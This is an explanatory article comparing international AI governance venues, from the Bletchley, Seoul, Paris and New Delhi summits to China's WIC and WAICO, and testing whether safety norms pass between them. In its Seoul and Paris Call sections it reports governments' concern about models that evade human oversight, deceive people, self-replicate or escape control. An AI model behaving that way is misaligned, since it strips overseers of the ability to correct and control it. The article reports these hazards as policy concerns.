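# Rival international venues for AI governance, and whether safety norms travel between them

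## The venues, and how to tell whether a norm has travelled

International AI governance consists of the declarations, codes of conduct, treaties and standing bodies through which governments try to agree on how people should build and use artificial intelligence. No single organisation runs it. National authorities wrote many of the early rules, but international organisations caught up quickly. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) counts 166 initiatives from international organisations between 2015 and 2021, against 154 from national authorities. Diplomacy sped up in autumn 2023. Within about a fortnight, China's president, Xi Jinping, announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, the G7 group of rich democracies issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley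 Park.

Governments have negotiated in several venues at once ever since, and membership differs between them. The United States and China both sit in the United Nations and in APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, and both sent delegations to Bletchley Park. The United States belongs to neither BRICS, a grouping of large emerging economies, nor the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a Eurasian security body. It has also stayed out of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models, so a precaution that only one side adopts leaves much of the risk in place.

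*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) distinguishes existing forums that added AI to their agendas from new ones devoted solely to AI. The UN, APEC, BRICS and the SCO are existing forums, while the summit series and WAICO are new. China's two big annual conferences, the World Internet Conference (WIC), known for its meetings in Wuzhen, and the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, fall in between because both started before the current rush of new AI forums. WAIC drew representatives of 102 countries and international organisations in 2026 and produced two action plans, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

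| Venue | Convener | Members | First meeting | Kind of output | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI summit series | A different host government each time | None fixed; 28 countries and the EU at the first | November 2023 | Declarations, company pledges | None |
| WIC | China | Companies, institutes and individuals | November 2014 | Reports, proposals | None |
| WAIC | Chinese ministries and Shanghai | None | September 2018 | Action plans, declarations | None |
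| WAICO | China | 29 states at the signing, more since | July 2026 (signing) | Founding agreement | Treaty, for states that ratify |
| BRICS | Rotating chair | 11 states (2025) | June 2009 | Leaders' declarations | None on AI |
| SCO | Rotating chair | 10 states | June 2001 | Leaders' declarations | None on AI |
| APEC | Rotating host | 21 economies | November 1989 | Leaders' and ministers' declarations | None |
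| United Nations | Standing organisation | 193 states | January 1946 | Assembly resolutions, expert panel, dialogue | None for the Assembly's AI resolutions |

The reported number of WAICO countries is still changing. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports 29 signatories at the ceremony on 16 July, and Fudan University (2026) records seven more signatures on 31 July, from Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. In November, the blogger Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) quoted a Foreign Ministry spokesman who said WAICO had 38 founding members and confirmed that China had ratified the agreement.

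Apart from the WAICO agreement, everything in the last column of the table is soft law, meaning recommendations, principles and declarations that no court will enforce. If these texts change what anyone does, they do so by some means other than legal obligation.

### What counts as a norm

Political scientists have studied such routes for decades, mostly in connection with human rights and the laws of war. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. By that definition, a safety norm in AI is a shared expectation about what developers or states should do to prevent serious harm, for instance that a company should test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A commitment is narrower, and exists when a named state or company has said it will follow the norm,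 whether or not the law requires it to.

Finnemore and Sikkink separate norms from conduct, because otherwise nobody could ask whether a norm had changed conduct. They look for evidence of a norm in how actors justify what they do. When the United States explained why it felt compelled to go on using landmines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised the emerging norm against them, since without the norm it would have had nothing to explain. A government that breaks a rule and tries to justify doing so may therefore be better evidence for the rule than one that signs it and then ignores it.

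Norm diffusion is the spread of a norm from one group to another because the first group held it. This causal link is hard to establish. In *Introduction*, which opens a set of articles on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) speak of diffusion only when earlier choices in other countries systematically influence a government's decision. Their null hypothesis is that each government decided independently.

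### How norms spread

Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages in the life cycle of a successful norm. It emerges when people with strong convictions, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a first group of governments to adopt it, usually through an organisation. It cascades when those governments draw in others, which feel pressure to conform and want legitimacy and esteem. Finally, governments internalise it, and people stop arguing about it.

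Finnemore and Sikkink place a tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade. In the studies they reviewed, it rarely came before a third of all states had adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 until 1930, to spread to twenty countries. Some forty-eight countries adopted it in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens, and they stress that many norms never reach the tipping point.

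A third of today's UN membership would be about 64 states, well above WAICO's membership or the attendance at Bletchley Park. It also matters which states adopt a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's purpose suffers without it. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they produced mines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. The ban spread without the United States, so a norm can spread without every critical state. For rules about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), the list of critical states is very short, and a norm with a hundred adherents that neither the United States nor China had adopted would have achieved little.

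The life cycle describes diffusion mainly from the sender's side. Acharya (2004), in *How Ideas Spread*, objected that scholars had come to see diffusion as teaching good global norms to people with backward local beliefs. In the cases Acharya studied, diffusion depended in large part on localisation, in which local actors actively reconstruct a foreign idea until it fits what they already believe and do. The idea of localisation comes from the history of Southeast Asia, whose rulers adopted the Indian ideas about authority that raised their own standing and cut the rest.

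Acharya's modern test case was ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which faced two imported proposals in the 1990s. The first was "common security", a European idea from the Cold War, relabelled as "cooperative security". ASEAN built a new regional security forum around it. The second would have loosened the group's most settled principle, that members keep out of one another's internal affairs, and it led only to some weak policy instruments.

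Localisation matters for AI because it predicts that a norm will look different when it reaches a new venue. The label is easy to overuse, since almost any two texts that partly resemble each other could pass as an original and its localised copy. It is useful only where there is evidence that local actors knew of the foreign idea.

Simmons and colleagues sort the ways in which one government's choice can affect another's into four mechanisms, each with its own empirical signature:

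- **Coercion.** A powerful state changes the costs and benefits that a weaker one faces, through force, money or control of expertise. To show it, a researcher has to name the coercer, establish that it wanted the policy and find the channel.
- **Competition.** A government adopts a rule because its rivals for investment or export markets have done so. Adoption should then follow the moves of those particular rivals.
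- **Learning.** New evidence changes what officials believe. Visible success in one country should come before adoption in the next.
- **Emulation.** A government adopts a policy because peers or respected experts regard it as the proper thing to do, whether or not anyone can tell if it works.

In the studies that Simmons and colleagues introduce, different policies spread for different reasons. Competition best explained the spread of bilateral investment treaties. Governments that shrank their public sectors acted on evidence that cuts helped growth and discounted evidence to the contrary, which is part learning and part emulation. Simmons and colleagues concede that the lines between these mechanisms are blurry. Learning in the strict sense is difficult for frontier AI because the catastrophes that the norms are meant to prevent have not happened and no government can point to a measurable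 success. Safety norms seem more likely to spread through emulation and competition.

### Why there are so many forums

Raustiala and Victor (2004) introduced the term "regime complex", later applied to AI governance, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*. A regime complex is a set of partially overlapping institutions on one subject, none of which ranks above the others. Raustiala and Victor studied the ownership of seeds and plant genes, which five international arrangements partly governed. They expected governments to shop for the forum that suited them best. They also expected that negotiators, unable to make every text consistent with all the others, would use broad wording that each party could interpret later.

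Tallberg and colleagues describe AI governance as a regime complex, as does the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If they are right, similar language in rival venues is weaker evidence that a norm has travelled than it seems, since vague phrases recur partly because everybody can sign them.

Some of the overlap is deliberate. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) examines what states do when they dislike an institution and cannot change it from within. Such states often use another multilateral body against it instead of submitting or acting alone. Morse and Keohane set three conditions for contested multilateralism: an institution with a mission and established rules already exists; a dissatisfied coalition moves its activity to a different institution; and the second institution's rules conflict with those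 of the first or significantly modify them.

A coalition can switch to a body that already exists, which is called regime shifting. Rich countries did this in the 1980s and 1990s, when they moved intellectual property from a UN agency, where poorer countries could block them, to the world trade talks. A coalition can also found a new body, such as the International Renewable Energy Agency, which is called competitive regime creation.

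It is not clear that the second label fits WAICO, though it is easy to see why people might use it. The summit series has no charter or fixed rules for WAICO to contradict. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and the founding agreement declares support for the UN Charter. WAICO has yet to write its rules, so it is not yet known whether they will conflict with anyone else's.

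Scholars also disagree about whether this kind of rivalry does harm. The Carnegie Endowment warns that contested multilateralism is particularly common between adversaries such as the United States and China and can damage wider cooperation. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues more hopefully that because a rival forum is expensive, building one is a credible sign that its founders are serious about their complaint. This signal can break a deadlock and lead the two institutions to accommodate each other in the long run.

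### Five kinds of evidence and three rival explanations

Evidence that a safety norm has passed from one venue to another can come at five steps, from the cheapest to the most costly to fake:

1. **Shared wording.** Two texts use the same distinctive terms.
2. **Traceable borrowing.** The later text cites the earlier one, the same person or office helped to draft both, or a government signed both.
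3. **A counterpart institution.** The receiving side sets up a body to do the same job, such as a testing institute.
4. **A domestic rule or company policy.** A regulator or a developer writes the norm into something with consequences at home.
5. **Changed conduct.** Somebody does what they would not otherwise have done: runs a test, delays a release, adds a label.

Meeting a later step does not imply meeting the earlier ones. A country can have the rule and the conduct without having imported either. Of the five steps, only borrowing bears directly on where a norm came from. A signature is weaker evidence of borrowing than a citation or a common drafter, since states readily sign what they already believe. The steps apply the same way whichever direction the norm is supposed to have moved.

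Two texts may be similar for three other reasons. The first is independent invention. Governments that face the same technology may well arrive at the same answers, and their aims do not differ much. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, finds that the United States, China and the EU have the same main policy objectives, including preventing harm and promoting innovation, but rank them differently.

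Two declarations may also be similar because they share a source, even if neither borrowed from the other. In 2019 the G20, including China, endorsed principles drawn from those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. Any two later declarations may have drawn on these texts.

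The last is that a government adopts the words for show. Simmons and colleagues cite research on labour treaties that guarantee welfare rights. Many countries ratified them, but welfare spending then rose only in developed countries. Simmons and colleagues do not attribute this to bad faith, since poor countries may have embraced the norm but lacked the means to carry it out. From outside, though, a sincere government without the means looks the same as a cynical one, and only the later steps of the test can show that the words had any effect.

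### One Chinese word for safety and security

Shared wording is weaker evidence than usual that a norm has travelled when one of the texts is Chinese, because the word *anquan* covers both safety (protection from accidents and unintended harm) and security (protection from enemies and attack). Russian *bezopasnost* and German *Sicherheit* are just as broad. China's Cybersecurity Law has *anquan* in its title, and so does the usual Chinese name for the AI Safety Summit. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, English speakers took it as a change of priorities, but a Chinese translator could leave the name unchanged.

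Translators of Chinese texts have to choose between "safety" and "security" when they render the word *anquan* in English. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) refers to "security and ethical challenges" in one sentence and, in the next, to an organisation meant to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The Chinese for both "security" and "safe" is most likely *anquan*. The choice can change how readers understand the stock phrase *anquan kekong*. In rules on bank technology a decade ago, translators rendered it as "secure and controllable", and foreign suppliers read it as a demand to buy Chinese. In a text about advanced AI, the same phrase can be translated as "safe and controllable", which to a Western safety researcher suggests keeping a powerful system under human control.

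Counting how often "safety" occurs in a translated declaration is almost useless, because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. The English text may use "safety" in a passage about political stability and "security" in one about a model that escapes its operators. A reader can learn more from the hazard the passage names and who or what needs protecting from it. The ambiguity is also useful in diplomacy, since two delegations can agree on *anquan* while meaning different things by it.

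### A worked example: labels on AI-generated content

The rule that people should be able to tell when a machine made a picture, a voice or a text now exists on both sides of the Pacific and in Europe. The dates show that the idea did not begin in the West and then spread to China.

In November 2022, China's internet regulator and two ministries issued rules on "deep synthesis", their term for deepfakes and other machine-generated media. The rules took effect on 10 January 2023 and required providers to add a technical mark to what their systems produced, and a conspicuous label wherever the content might mislead the public. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven American AI companies, including one to develop watermarks or records of origin for AI-generated sound and images. The G7 code followed on 30 October 2023, with a similar clause. The EU's AI Act,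 which came into force in August 2024, obliges providers to mark synthetic output in machine-readable form and users of the technology to disclose deepfakes. Those duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In March 2025 China issued detailed labelling measures, which have been in force since that September. They require a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, and platforms must check for the hidden one.

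So China had a binding rule in force six months before the American companies promised anything, which doesn't fit a simple account of the norm spreading from the West. Spread from China doesn't fit much better, because the European Commission had put a duty to disclose deepfakes into its draft of the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before the deep synthesis rules. But China had already required labels on faked audio and video in rules of November 2019. The earlier history looks more like several governments reacting to one shock. The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, and in 2019 a face-swapping app called Zao caused an outcry in China.

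The five steps give a mixed result. All the texts share some wording loosely, but only the White House commitments and the G7 code match closely. The relevant clause in each begins with "develop and deploy" and names provenance and watermarking. The United States helped produce both texts within four months, so borrowing is very probable. There is no comparable trace of borrowing between the Western and Chinese texts. China's 2025 measures name only Chinese laws and regulations as their basis, including the deep synthesis rules. No new counterpart institution appeared in China either; the regulator in charge had existed for years.

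The domestic rule and the change in conduct, however, are both clear. Large Chinese platforms such as WeChat and Douyin introduced labels when the measures took effect. They did so because Chinese law required it, so their conduct is not evidence that a foreign norm had reached China.

Some technical detail may still have travelled. From 2021, Western companies promoted embedding records of origin in media files, and the hidden label of 2025 resembles those records. Chinese engineers almost certainly knew of that work. But the deep synthesis rules had already called for a technical mark, so the resemblance is only weak evidence of borrowing.

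The labels also serve slightly different purposes. The European duty is based on people's interest in knowing what they are looking at. The Carnegie Endowment considers control over information the primary motive of China's AI rules, and a hidden label that identifies the provider and the item helps the authorities trace a file as well as helping the public judge it. Two governments can therefore impose nearly the same requirement but hold different norms, which comparing only the wording would miss.

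## The summit series from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summits allow a cleaner comparison than the labelling rules. Largely the same governments endorsed each declaration, and all the declarations are in English and on the same subject, so translation cannot explain changes in wording. According to Time, the summits began as a place for governments to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. The declaration from the fourth summit does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

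### Bletchley Park, November 2023

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union. New Zealand joined a year later. The governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They expected it to come either from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want, so the American and Chinese governments jointly acknowledged that a model might not do so.

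The governments said developers of frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and should meet it through safety tests and evaluations. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. Nobody promised to test a particular model or to act on a bad result. The text twice allows policies to differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so a government could endorse all of it without changing its domestic policy.

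The declaration also covers the digital divide, capacity building and the UN's development goals. Later summits moved these development issues to the top of the agenda.

On the second day a smaller group discussed testing in more detail. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China had endorsed the general warning, but neither China nor any Chinese developer was in this group.

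### Seoul, May 2024

Six months later the same ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration, whose text is in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as equal goals. They backed cooperation on safety research, including a network of national safety institutes, and left their ministers to describe particular dangers. They also pledged "to protect and promote democratic values", a phrase that appears in the UK government copy but in none of the other summit declarations.

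The next day, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit left "democratic values" out of their own text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates endorsed it but China did not, so the phrase alone probably does not explain China's absence. The statement names 27 countries and the EU, the same number given in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the UK government, which co-chaired the summit. Brazil, China and Ireland had been on the Bletchley list but were not on this one, which added Mexico and New Zealand.

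China did not endorse the result of the Seoul summit, for reasons that are unclear, but it may still have attended. South Korea's presidential office said beforehand that China would skip the leaders' video session and send a representative to the ministers' meeting. According to the UK government, the 16 companies that made safety commitments in Seoul included at least one from China.

The ministers wrote the most specific safety text of the series, naming two kinds of model capability that could pose severe risks. The first was giving real help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons. The second was being able, or inclined, to "evade human oversight", whether by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that the model copies and changes itself without permission. This second item expanded Bletchley's "issues of control"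 into a list of behaviours that an evaluator could look for.

The ministers also recognised a growing role for governments in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models that could pose severe risks. They agreed to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

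### Paris, February 2025

The Paris text did not include the proposals. France and India co-chaired the meeting, which they named the AI Action Summit. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has no clause on severe harm, model testing or loss of control. It instead covers energy use, jobs, market concentration and a platform for public-interest AI. The word "safe" appears only in a list of adjectives, between "ethical" and "secure". The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but the only risk they undertook to keep addressing was to "information integrity".

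The list of signatories contains 57 states, counting Estonia once although it is listed twice, along with the UN, the European Commission and a few private bodies such as the AI company Hugging Face. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Climate Action, which counted 61 countries, also noted their absence.

Britain refused to sign the declaration because it thought the text lacked substance, while the United States had lost interest in AI safety. A spokesperson for the British prime minister, quoted by TVC News, complained that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation.

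Near its end, the Paris statement lists the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai among the "next AI milestones" at which signatories would follow up their commitments. This explicit reference to a Chinese-convened venue is better evidence of travel between venues than any adjective their documents share. But the signatories were carrying forward the Paris agenda, which no longer included the Seoul thresholds.

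### New Delhi, February 2026

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised the declaration around seven "chakras", or pillars, most of them about access to AI and its economic use. An Indian embassy published the text with the names of its endorsers (AI Impact Summit, 2026). One passage, headed "Secure and Trusted AI", is close to the summits' original subject of safety. In it, the governments recognised "the importance of security in AI systems" and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and welcomed a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, the closest the text comes to testing. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and contains nothing on severe harm or loss of control.

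The United States and China endorsed the declaration, as Fortune (2026) also reported, and so did the United Kingdom. The embassy's list has 87 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund. It includes Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Other counts differ because countries kept joining. Dawn reported 86 countries on the day of release, and the IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) records three late additions, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala. The embassy had so far added only Bangladesh.

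The endorsement required very little of the United States. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the same summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. China could also accept the whole text without changing any of its rules.

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, already has the security passage word for word as it appears in the final version. Late-night bargaining in New Delhi therefore did not weaken the safety language. The declaration came out a day later than expected, but the delay can't have had much to do with that wording.

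| Text | Endorsers | China | US | UK | Severe harm | Testing | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 states, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Catastrophic" harm | A duty of developers | "Issues of control" |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 states, EU | No | Yes | Yes | Thresholds for severe risk | External evaluations | Models that "evade human oversight" |
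| Paris statement, 2025 | 57 states, various organisations | Yes | No | No | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 87 states, EU, one UN fund; two more states later | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Shared benchmarks | Nothing |

### Dilution, or the price of a larger membership

Many safety researchers think the summits' safety agenda has simply been diluted. After Paris, the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told the Deccan Herald that ambiguous pledges were "a step backwards". He wanted the summit to turn the voluntary commitments of Bletchley and Seoul into requirements to test new systems before release and share the results. Anthropic called Paris a "missed opportunity". The best evidence for this view is the abandoned work on thresholds, because governments missed a timetable they had set themselves. In Seoul they said what they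 hoped to have ready for Paris, and the Paris statement contains none of it.

The other reading is that vaguer language was needed to bring in more countries. Most of those that joined after Bletchley have no company that builds frontier models, so they gain little from thresholds for severe risk but would benefit from cheaper computing power and training. On this view, a thin text that nearly ninety governments will endorse preserves a forum that includes both the United States and China and can return to harder subjects later. Brookings found that safety still played a part in the discussions at New Delhi, although it described the summit as the high point of a drift from safety towards the spread of AI, and as more trade show than policy conference.

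The lists of endorsers count against the simple form of the membership argument. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi text. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda all accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023, and all but Brazil later accepted Seoul's language about models that evade oversight. So developing countries do not generally refuse to sign warnings about advanced AI. Perhaps the sixty or so newer endorsers would have refused, but nothing in the published texts shows that anyone asked them to sign such a warning.

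Two other changes between Seoul and New Delhi probably explain more than the wider membership does. The first is the change of host. The host country drafts the declaration, and France and India both wanted a summit about investment and access. The second is the American election of November 2024. The Biden administration had helped to write the Seoul text, but the Trump administration would not sign even the mild Paris statement. It signed in New Delhi, where the text mentioned "security" but not "safety". If widening the membership did weaken the language on safety, part of that weakening may have come from bringing the United States back.

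China's endorsements do not track the strength of the safety language either. China endorsed the gravest warning in the series, at Bletchley, did not endorse the most detailed text, in Seoul, and endorsed the two texts that had least to do with safety. This record is hard to explain as either avoiding or welcoming talk of catastrophe. China may simply prefer texts negotiated by all the participants to texts that began among a group of American allies.

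The Bletchley and Seoul texts named weapons, deception and loss of control as hazards. The New Delhi text refers only to "potential security aspects", with no indication of what might go wrong or for whom. It also switches from "safety" to "security". That change would disappear in Chinese, where both words are *anquan*, but the omission of the hazards would be clear in any translation.

The lost wording mattered mostly as leverage. The Bletchley and Seoul texts were not binding, and a company that tests its models does not stop because a later declaration omits testing. But after Seoul, critics could point to a sentence that 27 governments had endorsed and ask what those governments had done about it, and the New Delhi declaration contains no such sentence.

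### Who led the summits

The first two summits can fairly be called "Western-led" because the G7 and three close partners handled the work on testing and then issued the leaders' declaration in Seoul. Attendance was broader, with about half of the countries at Bletchley coming from outside Europe and North America. South Korea, which co-chaired the Seoul summit with Britain, is not geographically Western but is an American ally.

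The label fits Paris badly, since India was co-chair, China signed, and the two governments most closely identified with the Bletchley agenda refused to sign. It hardly fits New Delhi, where the Indian government set the agenda on its own terms and most of the endorsers came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. Research on the spread of safety norms therefore has to specify which summit it is comparing with the Chinese venues, because the New Delhi text differs from the Seoul text as much as many Chinese documents do.

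### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a report on what frontier AI can do and what dangers it poses, and the report kept that subject even as the focus of the summit declarations changed. The British government told the UK Parliament after the summit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead this "State of the Science" report, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain's AI Safety Institute supplied the staff. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before Paris, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi.

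About thirty participating countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominate one expert to the report's advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and a team of independent writers decide what goes in. This gives governments less control than they have at the UN's climate panel, where they approve the main summary line by line. The writers can therefore be blunt, and a government can nominate an expert without accepting the findings.

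China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences for the first edition, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University were among the senior advisers. China also backed the second edition. The United States had nominated an expert for the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed when it appeared.

This matters more than most signatures for tracing norms. If a Chinese document later describes loss of control in the same terms as a British one, the resemblance would point to a shared source, since both could have taken the wording from the report, which Chinese scientists helped to write.

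### The G7's Hiroshima Process

The G7 started its own track, the Hiroshima AI Process, in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. The process produced guiding principles and the October 2023 code of conduct. In the code, the G7 asks developers to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, and share information about incidents.

The OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025 to find out whether developers follow the code. Participating developers fill in a long questionnaire on how they assess risk, secure their models and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations reported in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, but no Chinese developers. Participation is voluntary and the OECD does not verify the answers, so the framework provides evidence about company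 policy (the fourth of the five steps) but rather little about what companies do.

Political support for the Hiroshima Process has been uneven. G7 leaders did not mention it in the texts they issued at their summit in Évian in June 2026. But France, which hosted that summit, listed it first among the precedents when it convened a smaller meeting on AI safety five months later.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

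On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The resulting declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), revives the language of Seoul and strengthens some of it. The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models that covers misuse, "model misalignment" and "loss of control". Governments and companies are to warn each other about serious incidents and to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

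Developers made some promises of their own, which the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives in full. The most concrete is to build mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". No earlier text in the summit series covered developers' internal work in this way. The clause matters because a company's most capable model may be unreleased.

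Other clauses are weaker than they first appear. Developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but only to standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so the clause requires nothing where there are none. The Call sets no deadlines, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that it also contains no shared limits on risk. The article reports that the French group CeSIA objected that the Call lacked teeth.

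Official copies of the declaration list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch copy, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The most likely explanation is that these three joined late, since the Canadian page describes the list as open and still changing. The Canadian text also lacks the word "verification" in a sentence where the French and Dutch copies have it, which suggests it is an earlier version. But the Dutch list omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, which the Canadian list includes, so it is not just the Canadian list with later additions. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that the British prime minister took part but does not mention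 a signature.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. The Call therefore lacks both of the critical states, in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable models, did sign, and their signatures may matter more in practice than those of several governments.

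The Call is clear evidence of borrowing, since it cites the Seoul company commitments and the Hiroshima Process by name, but not the Paris or New Delhi declarations. The norm passed from one group of mostly Western governments to another and skipped the two large summits in between. The Call also lends some support to the argument that wider membership weakens the language, because the stronger language returned in a group of fewer than ten governments. However, AI had advanced a great deal since February, and alarm alone might have produced the same text.

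Britain wants to propose the stronger language to a larger group. The UK government's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, sets out a plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Its core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and it would also have independent experts check how developers manage risk. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Russia, so a compact that kept that principle would combine New Delhi's breadth with something like Seoul's content. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in the series in Geneva in 2027.

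## The World Internet Conference

The World Internet Conference (WIC) began nine years before the first AI summit, and for most of its history it dealt with the internet in general. Unlike the newer venues, it therefore offers a long record of what happened when China promoted a norm abroad. That norm was cyber sovereignty, the claim that each state has the right to govern the internet within its borders. More recently the WIC has turned to AI. In November 2025 a group of its experts proposed measures against loss of control that went further than any declaration the AI summits had produced by then.

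### From a yearly meeting to an organisation

Officials, executives and researchers have met at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, a town in eastern China, since 2014. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, organised the early meetings with the government of Zhejiang province. In July 2022 the conference became an international organisation headquartered in Beijing. The World Internet Conference (2025) names six founders: Alibaba, Tencent, the GSMA (the trade association of mobile phone operators), a research laboratory in Zhejiang, and the Chinese state bodies CNCERT (which responds to computer emergencies) and CNNIC (which runs the .cn domain).

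Both state bodies answer to the CAC. The organisation's first chairman, Zhuang Rongwen, headed the CAC at the time, and its secretary-general, Ren Xianliang, is a former deputy head of the CAC.

The WIC is an international organisation whose members are companies, associations, research institutes and individuals rather than states. About a hundred members joined at the start, from some twenty countries. Its publications don't commit any government, but a body this close to the CAC is unlikely to publish something that the Chinese authorities strongly oppose. If an idea appears in a WIC document, Beijing probably tolerates it but has not necessarily adopted it.

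The WIC began its work on AI with a working group, which issued a consensus on responsible generative AI in 2023. In 2024 the WIC set up a permanent AI committee, with separate programmes on standards, on industry, and on safety and governance.

### What became of cyber sovereignty

In a 2010 white paper, the Chinese government declared that the internet on Chinese territory falls under Chinese sovereignty. In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN Secretary-General a draft code of conduct for information security. States that subscribed to it would have promised to help curb information that incites terrorism, secession or extremism, or that damages another country's "spiritual and cultural environment". In January 2015 all six countries then in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) sponsored a revised draft, which dropped the reference to the spiritual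 and cultural environment but kept the duty to curb separatist and extremist information.

The conference in Wuzhen was supposed to win wider support for China's approach to internet governance. On the last night of the 2014 meeting, the organisers pushed a draft declaration under guests' hotel doors and asked for comments by morning. The draft called for respect for the "internet sovereignty" of all countries. Some guests objected, and the organisers dropped it. A year later Xi Jinping opened the summit in person and put respect for cyber sovereignty first among four principles for governing the internet.

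Small groups of government experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, negotiated over the same issues at the UN. In 2013 one of these groups agreed that international law applies to what states do online, and that state sovereignty applies to the networks and equipment on a state's territory. Another drew up eleven voluntary norms in 2015, including that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure and should respect human rights online. The General Assembly endorsed the norms without a vote.

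The agreed UN texts include the word "sovereignty" but omit most of what the SCO countries wanted it to cover. The draft code never came to a vote. The experts noted that it existed but did not adopt the duty to curb separatist information. Russia has long wanted a binding treaty on how states behave online, but in July 2025 UN members agreed instead to set up a permanent forum to discuss the subject. In December 2024 they adopted a cybercrime convention that Russia had first proposed, but negotiators left out the extremist speech offences that Russia and some others had asked for. The convention's article on sovereignty closely follows older UN treaties on organised crime and corruption.

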